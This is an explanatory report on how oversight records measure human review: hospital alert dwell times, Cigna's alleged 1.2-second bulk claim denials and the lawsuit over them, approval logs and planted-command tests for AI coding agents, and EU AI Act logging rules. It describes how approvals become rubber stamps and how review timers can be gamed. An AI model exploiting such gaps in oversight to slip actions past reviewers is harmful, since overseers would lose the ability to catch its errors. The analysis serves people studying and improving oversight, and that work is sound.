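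The longest dwell time in the children's hospital data was 4,913 seconds, or almost 82 minutes. Reading a warning about two drugs doesn't take that long, so the prescriber had probably left the computer. Elias and colleagues excluded times over 10 minutes for this reason. Even one such value can distort the mean. If a doctor closes nine alerts in 3 seconds each and a tenth after 4,913 seconds, the mean is 494 seconds but the median is 3.

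A ten-minute limit on recorded viewing time removes obvious absences but keeps shorter ones. If a clinician leaves an alert open while spending five minutes at a bedside, the alert can still appear to have been carefully considered.

Researchers who want a typical time can discard extreme values, but an oversight record should keep them and mark them as possible absences, because an investigator may be able to check a particular gap against phone records or activity on another computer.

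### Measuring alert fatigue

Fast dismissals are often attributed to alert fatigue, in which people pay too little attention to alerts because they get too many, or too many irrelevant ones. The time spent viewing alerts doesn't seem to be the main cause of this fatigue. At Duke, the median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, and median monthly viewing time was 49 seconds for inpatient alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient ones. Elias and colleagues think the interruptions are a more likely cause. But the 5% of clinicians who saw the most alerts received 41% of the total, averaging 169 a month.

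An override doesn't by itself show fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, comes at the wrong moment or concerns a known exception. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues write that fatigue is a more likely explanation if clinicians override all types of alert at similar rates. Large differences between types suggest that clinicians are still choosing which alerts to act on, even if they sometimes choose badly.

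Ray and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which was simply the number of alerts. Ten reviews reported override rates, three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and two reported response times. None reported both appropriateness and response time.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences. This can separate tired clinicians from worse alerts, as in an invented example with 100 alerts in each period:

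| Period | Alerts that need action | Alerts overridden | Overridden wrongly | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Alerts become less relevant | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| Clinicians pay less attention | 20 | 95 | 15 | 85% |

The override rate rises to 95% in both later periods, but only in the last do clinicians make more mistakes.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their proposal. It requires experts to judge a sample of responses, which is far more expensive than subtracting timestamps. Hospitals would also have to measure the baseline early. Dwell times for Duke's blood pressure alert settled within three months, so a hospital that started measuring in the fourth might treat responses that had already deteriorated as normal. Even an early baseline won't identify someone who never paid attention, because their performance won't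 decline from it.

### What to store with the latency

The same uncertainty affects an insurer's average of seconds per claim or a person's quick approval of an AI agent's request. Other details in the record can narrow down what a short or long latency means, as in these invented cases:

| Latency | Length of item | Earlier exposures to the same item | Evidence opened | Reasonable interpretation |
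|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 7 words | 0 | No | The reviewer had time to read the item but not to check it |
| 3 seconds | 26 words | 0 | No | The reviewer probably did not read the whole item |
| 3 seconds | 26 words | 40 | No | The reviewer recognised the item or dismissed it from habit |
| 3 seconds | 26 words | 0 | Yes, for four minutes before the item appeared | The reviewer may already have made the decision |
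| 9 minutes | 26 words | 0 | No | The reviewer was probably away or working elsewhere |

The software should store each alert's exact text and word count, because later edits to the alert would otherwise make old latencies misleading. It should also store what the reviewer had to do to close the alert, because adding a compulsory text box will raise latencies even if reviewers don't think any harder.

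Audit trails need to record how many times a reviewer has already seen the same message, both across all cases and for the current case. Forty catheter alerts about 40 patients require 40 decisions, while eight alerts about one patient may require only one or two.

Whether the reviewer opened the evidence is often more informative than the latency. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose. Doctors went straight on to the patient's record after 34% of them. The rate was 55% for alerts recommending a medication and 28% for those that only gave information. When doctors did not go straight to the record, the alert stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds, which would be unusually long for a Duke pop-up. Some of those doctors may have known the patient well enough not to need the record.

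The record also has to link each response to later actions on the same case. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians who had not overridden an alert later placed the original order again. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A log that stopped at the first response would have shown those physicians as following the advice.

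## Bulk approval: Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second average

A reviewer makes one decision in response to a pop-up alert, so the latency measures the time taken for that decision. In a bulk approval, one action decides many cases at once, and the time the reviewer spent on each is much less clear. The best-known example comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account, and a lawsuit over the practice has not yet gone to trial.

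### How a claim went through PxDx

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to Rucker and colleagues, who relied on company documents and interviews with former executives and doctors, it worked like this:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor sent Cigna a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
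3. Software compared the codes with the list and picked out claims that didn't match.
4. Those claims went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims.
5. The medical director signed the denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files.
6. The patient received a letter, signed by the medical director, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

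The medical director was therefore approving the software's recommendation to deny. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 claims took about 10 seconds. Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them.

One denied claim was for a $350 vitamin D test that a doctor had ordered for a patient with bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor apparently consulted the records, so opening the file doesn't guarantee a sound decision.

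It is unclear how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials Cigna's customers appealed were overturned. That figure appears to come from a congressional letter quoted by ProPublica in May 2023, where it refers to requests for advance approval under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people on Medicare). PxDx, by contrast, checks claims after treatment. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

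### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

The average came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast Cigna's doctors worked, according to ProPublica's May 2023 article. Medical directors received a spreadsheet each month. A column headed "PxDx" gave the number of cases each director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. Neither article explains how Cigna measured the time.

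The 1.2-second figure may have been a target rather than a measured average. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) examines Cigna's spreadsheets for January and February 2022, which gave each type of task a "handle time". Cigna said this was the average time its medical directors took to reach a decision. Debby Day, a former medical director, said it was the most time they were supposed to take. This disagreement applies to the 1.2 seconds if that was the handle time for PxDx. Cigna also said that the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, but did not explain how.

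The original web article had a counter showing how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader was on the page. In one printed copy, the counter shows 6,618 claims after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds (5,515 seconds), which is 1.2 claims per second. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the total would have been about 4,600.

### Cigna's account

On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and medical directors review those whose codes don't match. Patients have already had their treatment by then, and their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna says that Medicare uses a similar process, that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that any savings go to its clients, such as employers.

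The number of bulk denials could still be large. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, the software handled about 5 million claims in those two months. In its statement, Cigna does not say how long medical directors spend on the claims that reach them, or whether they open the patients' files.

Cigna (2023) said in a press release that the software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though nothing in the published accounts suggests machine learning. A doctor who signs 50 denials unread has reviewed none of them, whether a list or a neural network produced them. But a fixed list is easier to check in advance, because it always treats the same pair of codes the same way. A doctor could examine the list once and then check a sample of its denials. An accurate record would describe this as a review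 of the rule, not as 50 separate decisions by the doctor.

### What the average hides

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. Rucker and colleagues report that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same average, or about an hour per working day. These totals are plausible working times, but they don't show how the time was divided between claims.

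Three medical directors denied about 121,000, 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months. If those were the same two months as the 300,000 denials, the three directors made nearly nine-tenths of them. The former doctor's estimate of 50 claims in 10 seconds is 0.2 seconds each, a sixth of the average, so some batches may have taken much longer than others.

In this invented example, three reviewers each deny 1,000 claims in 20 minutes:

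| What the reviewer does | Largest batch | Files opened | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens each claim and denies it separately | 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 seconds |
| Signs 20 batches of 50, taking a minute over each | 50 | 0 | 1.2 seconds |
| Studies four files for four minutes each, then signs the other 996 together in four minutes | 996 | 4 | 1.2 seconds |

Only the third reviewer gave any files proper attention, and only those of four patients. The average time per decision is the same in all three cases, but none of the third reviewer's decisions took close to that time.

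Decision latency has the opposite problem. If 50 claims appear on the screen together and the reviewer signs them all a minute later, each has a latency of 60 seconds. An analyst who added these up would credit the reviewer with 50 minutes of work. Dividing the minute by 50 gives 1.2 seconds per claim, but this assumes the reviewer spent the same time on each claim.

To avoid both errors, the software should give each bulk action its own identifier and record how many cases it covered, how long the list was on screen and what information was shown about each case. It should also record whether the reviewer opened each case's file before deciding. With these fields, an auditor could have told the three reviewers apart without estimating reading speed. The number of cases removed from each batch is also useful, because a reviewer who takes 3 claims out of 50 for a closer look has probably read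 at least part of the list.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The lawsuit began in July 2023 in a federal court in California. Its six named plaintiffs, who wanted to represent other members of Cigna-run health plans, alleged that PxDx had decided their claims although their plans promised a decision by a medical director. They also cited a California law that allows only a competent, licensed clinician to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary.

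The judge ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case on 31 March 2025. At that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) therefore treats the 1.2 seconds as an allegation. The plaintiffs' three claims fared differently:

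| Claim | Survived for | Reason for dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of benefits, under federal law | Nobody | The plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment, and one had sued too late |
| Breach of the duty to run the plan according to its terms, under federal law | Three plaintiffs | PxDx had not decided the other three plaintiffs' claims |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Two plaintiffs | PxDx had not decided three plaintiffs' claims, and a fourth had sued too late |

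Cigna had argued that because its doctors used PxDx, they made the decisions. The judge rejected this reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. He was ruling on what the plans and the law require, and whether Cigna's doctors worked that way remains to be proved.

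The judge did decide one factual question on evidence, finding that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Patients can't see how an insurer reached its decision, so they depend on the insurer's records to show whether a person or a program made it.

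In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

By 24 August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that day, proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of members, with arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut shares witnesses and document searches with this one, and either case could reveal how Cigna calculated the 1.2 seconds.

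### What US rules require

Several US rules, including the California law in the Cigna case, require a clinician to decide, or at least review, a denial on medical grounds. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, extends the principle to AI tools, which must also consider the patient's individual circumstances. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials individually. Federal Medicare Advantage rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review such a denial before the plan issues it.

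Other rules address the quality of the review. Rucker and colleagues cite a California regulation that requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a Maryland law that requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible. Maryland's insurance regulator told them that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply.

Employers' health plans are harder for states to regulate because federal law overrides many state rules about them. The judge in the Cigna case held that federal law does not override California's requirement, because the requirement regulates insurance. The surviving federal claim depends on the plans' promise that a medical director would decide, so a similar claim would be harder to bring against a plan without that promise.

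None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to record how long the clinician spent, how many claims were in the batch or whether the clinician opened the file. An insurer could therefore comply with all of them and have no record showing that it did. Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

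### Would a minimum review time help?

A regulator could require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each case before accepting a machine's recommendation. Rucker and Armstrong found that Cigna's handle time for advance approval requests was four minutes. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors. Cigna sent its monthly spreadsheet to just over 70 doctors.

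If reviews had a minimum time, the insurer would probably pay many of the claims without reviewing them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told Rucker and colleagues that it had been cheaper to pay low-cost claims than to review them. This would help patients with small claims, but the insurer would also pay for some tests they didn't need.

Reviewers could leave a claim open without reading it until the minimum time had passed, as they could with any review time that managers check. Software that timed each claim separately would be even easier to fool, because a reviewer could open 50 claims in 50 windows and meet the four-minute minimum for all of them at once. The software can prevent this by counting only the time when a claim is in the active window, so that 50 claims take at least 200 minutes.

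A doctor could still spend the four minutes idly, but the insurer would save no money because it would have to pay for that time anyway. The minimum also makes impossible workloads visible without timing data. Denying 60,000 claims in a month at four minutes each would take one doctor 4,000 hours, and the longest month has 744.

A more serious problem is that a minimum review time can take time away from difficult cases. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 100 cases, of which 90 need 2 minutes and 10 need 30 minutes. That fills the day exactly. With a four-minute minimum, the easy cases take six hours, leaving 12 minutes for each of the hard ones. The rule would work only if the employer also reduced the number of cases.

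Employers may do the opposite and use the same data to speed reviewers up. Rucker and Armstrong found that they could reproduce most doctors' scores on Cigna's spreadsheet with this formula:

score = cases decided × handle time ÷ time worked

A doctor who decided 60 requests for advance approval in an eight-hour day would score 60 × 4 ÷ 480, or 50%. Cigna told Day to score at least 70% or risk dismissal. To reach 70%, she would have to decide 84 such requests a day, at an average of less than six minutes each. Cigna denied using the spreadsheet to track individual doctors' speed, but said managers might use it to discuss why one doctor's figures differed greatly from others'.

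The minimum is also safer if it applies whenever a reviewer agrees with the AI system, whatever the system recommends, rather than only to denials. If only denials took four minutes, reviewers would have a reason to approve. In insurance that favours the patient, but where an AI system recommends approving a loan or a medical device, it would encourage reviewers to accept the system's mistakes.

Regulators could instead use review times to choose which decisions to check. A second clinician could re-examine the fastest decisions and a random sample of the rest, so that reviewers could not escape scrutiny just by waiting before they decided. To test whether the extra time had improved the reviews, an insurer could run seeded-error tests, planting claims whose codes don't match but whose files clearly justify payment. A reviewer who denied them after four minutes would have met the minimum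 without doing the review.

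## Approving the actions of AI agents: what is recorded about the person who approves

AI agents are AI systems that can act through other software, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. They usually ask a person to approve one action at a time, before taking it, whereas Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches after patients had been treated. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these requests comes from coding agents. Users grant nearly all of them, and the standard logs contain little that could show whether users read a request before granting it.

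### What the log keeps of a permission request

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. When the user has chosen to approve actions manually, a request works like this:

1. The user gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file.
3. The software compares the action with its built-in rules and the user's saved ones. It allows some actions, such as reading a file, without asking.
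4. For the rest, it shows the user a prompt and holds the action. The user can allow the action once, allow it and similar ones from then on, refuse it, or dismiss the prompt.
5. The software carries out or drops the action. If the organisation has switched logging on, it also logs the decision.

Codex, a rival agent from OpenAI, asks for approval less often. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its usual settings let it edit files and run commands in its working folder without approval, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Approval rates for the two products would therefore not be comparable.

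Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* lists the fields in Claude Code's log. This table compares them with what an investigator might want to know about an approval:

| Question | Claude Code's log |
|---|---|
| Who decided, and in which session? | Recorded |
| What kind of tool did the agent want to use? | Recorded |
| What exactly was the command? | Only with detailed logging switched on |
| Did the user accept or reject it, and when? | Recorded |
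| Did a person or a saved rule decide? | Recorded, but with some ambiguity |
| How long did the request wait for an answer? | Only in optional traces, a test feature that is off by default |
| How many other agents was the person running? | No field |
| Did the person open the proposed changes? | No field |

Without detailed logging, the entry for an approved command records only that, for example, user 14 accepted a shell command at 15:02. An investigator could not tell from the entry which command the user approved.

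Standing permissions cause the ambiguity in the fifth row. A user who clicks "Yes, and don't ask again" approves future actions in bulk. Claude Code logs that click as the user's decision, but in ordinary interactive use it applies the label "config" to later actions allowed by the same rule. It also uses that label for actions that company policy allows and for tools that are inherently safe, and the entry doesn't show which of the three reasons applied. An auditor therefore can't tell from these entries how many actions a single click covered.

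Codex's log similarly records whether a request was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration, but OpenAI leaves exporting these logs off by default. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses the logs, including the approval decisions, to investigate security alerts. The main purpose of this record, like that of the hospital audit log, is security.

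If a log has no approval entries, researchers can only calculate the maximum time a user could have taken to approve a command. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses records of Codex sessions, does this by subtracting the time the command ran from the total time between request and result. If a command took 90 seconds in total and ran for 10, the user took at most 80 seconds to approve it. The actual approval time could be much lower, because the 80 seconds also include any delay in starting the command.

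### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't show carelessness

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Neither article gives a sample size or period for these rates, so the difference between 93% and 97% doesn't establish that approval became more common.

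Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because most commands are probably harmless. In each of these invented cases, a user receives 1,000 requests and refuses 30, which gives an approval rate of 97%:

| Requests that should be refused | Refused correctly | Refused for other reasons | Missed | Share caught |
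|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 29 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% |

In the last case, the approval rate proves that the user missed something, because the agent made more bad requests than the user refused. In the other three cases, an auditor would also have to know which requests were bad to tell whether the user missed any.

The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users do push back on some requests. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to want an alternative to a command that lists the files in a folder.

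### A test with planted commands

Better evidence of inattention comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, which decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

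The testers added very little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all requests, so testers late in a session may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. Checking this would require the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, which Anthropic does not report.

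The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but the late group could also have contained more careless testers from the start, because people who approve quickly may get through more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Seeing more alerts did not make the students in Baysari and colleagues' prescribing experiment less accurate. But Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, and a long run of harmless prompts may reduce accuracy more than the number of prompts itself.

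The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because the automated check is part of its product.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work, so the approval method may not explain the whole gap.

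In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code now returns to manual approval only after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, though the agent may also ask the user about a blocked action. The requests that still reach a person are therefore more likely to be risky, so the old 97% figure is a poor baseline for judging how people answer them.

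### What experienced users do instead

Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

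Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to watching for problems.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the two rates are separate averages, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt. The most experienced group is also unusual, since reaching 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February takes about five sessions a day. Some of the apparent change could come from lighter users never reaching that group.

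Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of checking. Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the reasons for 500,000 of them:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
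| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason, and perhaps part of the second, clearly involves noticing a problem with the agent's work. A user who watches attentively for an hour and finds nothing to correct may leave the same log as one who ignores the session.

Anthropic examined a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A model classified the actions without access to any later review in the customers' own systems, so the true rates may be higher.

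### Several agents at once

When an agent works for a long time without help, its user can start another. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures don't show how many agents people supervise at once, the equivalent of the number of open records in the hospital trial.

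Suppose a developer has three agents running in separate windows and returns from a phone call just after 10:06 to find a request from each:

| Agent | Request appears | Developer approves | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:00 | 10:06:10 | 6 minutes 10 seconds |
| B | 10:02:00 | 10:06:14 | 4 minutes 14 seconds |
| C | 10:05:30 | 10:06:20 | 50 seconds |

An auditor who saw only the six-minute waiting time in agent A's log might think the developer had spent all of it considering the request. With all three logs, the auditor can see that the developer approved B's request 4 seconds after A's, and C's 6 seconds after that. These short gaps could also mislead the auditor if the developer read all three requests before answering any of them. The auditor could check this only if the software recorded when each request was in the active window.

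Claude Code's log doesn't record how many agents a user is running at once, but an organisation that collects all its logs centrally could estimate the number from overlapping sessions under the same user ID. The estimate would include sessions the user left open and forgot, and would miss agents from other companies. It could also count several agents as one, because an agent can start helpers within its own session.

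More agents also mean more history to read. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, some message or result contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample contained only failures, so the figures don't show how often such contradictions appear in successful runs.

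A permission prompt that shows only the latest command would hide most of this evidence, so an oversight record for agents should include which earlier steps the reviewer opened and whether they opened the proposed change.

### Oversight as a job

Workload is only one reason why a reviewer might stop paying attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops the team ran with specialists in psychology and computer science. The participants checked an AI system's grading of student tests, then discussed what they needed and designed paper versions of a better interface.

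They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the system's likely weaknesses. As with Cigna's claims, an average time per answer would not show which approach a person had taken.

Faas and colleagues connected these experiences to an existing theory of work design, which holds that good work is stimulating, lets people use and develop their skills, gives them some control, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they produced a list of 12 considerations for designers. The workshops identified what reviewers wanted but did not test whether the resulting designs help reviewers catch more errors.

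*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study of reviewers in an ordinary job. Eight university tutors spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

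The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable, but the work was repetitive and they could not see whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers made six changes to the interface for the final weeks. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting, and a way to share cases with other tutors created a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, with some reason, since the lecturer used their collective feedback to update the assistant only once.

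The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how common these problems are or how much the changes helped. But it shows that a reviewer can have a light caseload and still lose interest. A record of open cases and review times would not have included the tutors' main complaint. An organisation could also log what happened after each correction, and whether anyone told the reviewer.

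### Indicators of effective review

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes seven conditions for effective human review, each with indicators that an auditor could check:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task unaided | Share of planted faults caught without help |
| The reviewer has enough time | Median review time against the time available; queue depth, or the number of cases waiting |
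| The reviewer has the necessary information | Missing fields in decision records |
| The reviewer judges the case before seeing the AI system's answer | Share of decisions with such a judgement on record; rate of disagreement |
| The reviewer stays alert | Share of planted faults caught over time; override rate against the AI system's measured error rate |
| The reviewer is independent of the system's builders | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
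| The reviewer can stop the system | Time taken to stop it in exercises |

Ghanem reports no new experiment and presents the article's main claims as hypotheses. Earlier research supports some of the conditions. For example, people rely less blindly on a machine if they have to form their own judgement first. But that doesn't show that the matching indicator predicts how many errors a reviewer will catch. Anthropic's experiment comes closest to testing any of the hypotheses, because it measured how the share of planted errors that reviewers caught changed over a session.

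The time indicators could look normal even when the reviewer is badly overloaded. Suppose a request arrives every 30 seconds and a careful review takes 60, so that reviewing every request carefully would take two hours of work in every hour. A reviewer who spends 5 seconds on each request will have no queue and a median review time well below the 30 seconds available. To detect the overload, the organisation has to measure separately how long a careful review takes.

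Comparing a reviewer's overrides with the system's error rate is informative only over enough requests. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not really reviewing it. But if 1% of requests are bad, a run of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none, in which case a careful reviewer would have nothing to refuse. Over 500 requests, that chance falls below 1%, so refusing none of them would be strong evidence of a problem.

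Testing the effects of queue depth and the number of agents would require a different experiment, because Anthropic's compared earlier and later points in a session, not people supervising different numbers of agents or working to different deadlines. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than approving every action beforehand. The testers' falling catch rate fits the part of this prediction about approvals, but Anthropic did not test checking a sample.

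A direct test would randomly assign people to supervise one, three or six agents, plant a dangerous request at a random point, and count how many people refused it. If people with one agent caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the study would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. Planting several dangerous requests in each session would reduce the number of people needed, but anyone who spotted the first might start looking for more.

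## What European law requires oversight records to contain

The companies that make coding agents decide what goes into a permission log. The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights to produce logs and to be overseen by competent people, but it contains almost nothing about recording how those people did the work. The relevant duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, data protection law is more likely to require an organisation in Europe to prove what its reviewers did, as it required of Uber in 2023.

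### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

The logging and oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. Others are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer, so a hospital that buys an AI tool for reading scans is a deployer.

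Four articles matter most for oversight records: Article 12 on logging, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 19 on the provider's logs and Article 26 on the deployer's duties. None of them applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for systems in products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities, and does not change the wording of the four articles.

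A duty to support staff's "AI literacy" does apply, but the same law weakened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but they can't yet enforce the four articles.

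Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. If a provider first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules won't apply to it, even for copies sold years later. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### What the logs must contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list any fields that the logs must contain.

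The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face from a street camera in a police database. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the minimum contents of these logs:

- the start and end of each use of the system
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item relates to a rule in Article 14 that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

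Even this longer list leaves out most of what an investigator would need. Suppose the police run a face recognition system from 9 am to 5 pm and it finds a match at 11 am. One officer compares the two faces for ten minutes. The second officer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and agrees after three seconds. The minimum log would contain the eight-hour period, the database, the image and both officers' names. The log would look the same if both had examined the faces carefully without seeing each other's answer.

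Article 12 is hard to read as a general duty to log every reviewer's caseload. It refers to tracing how the AI system functions, and lawmakers required logs to identify reviewers for only one category of system. A regulator could still argue that the article requires more than its wording lists. If a system is safe only because a person checks its output, monitoring its operation arguably means monitoring the check as well.

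Companies may still record more than the minimum because their compliance software checks for it. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at the travel technology company Amadeus, describes a tool that finds gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. The tool treats an operator's ID as a mandatory log field, along with the time, the input, the output, the system's ID and any risk flags. Requiring the operator's ID is the team's interpretation, since the Act requires reviewers' identities only for biometric systems. The tool has no field for review time or the number of open cases, so a company could pass this part of the check without recording either.

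### How long the logs last

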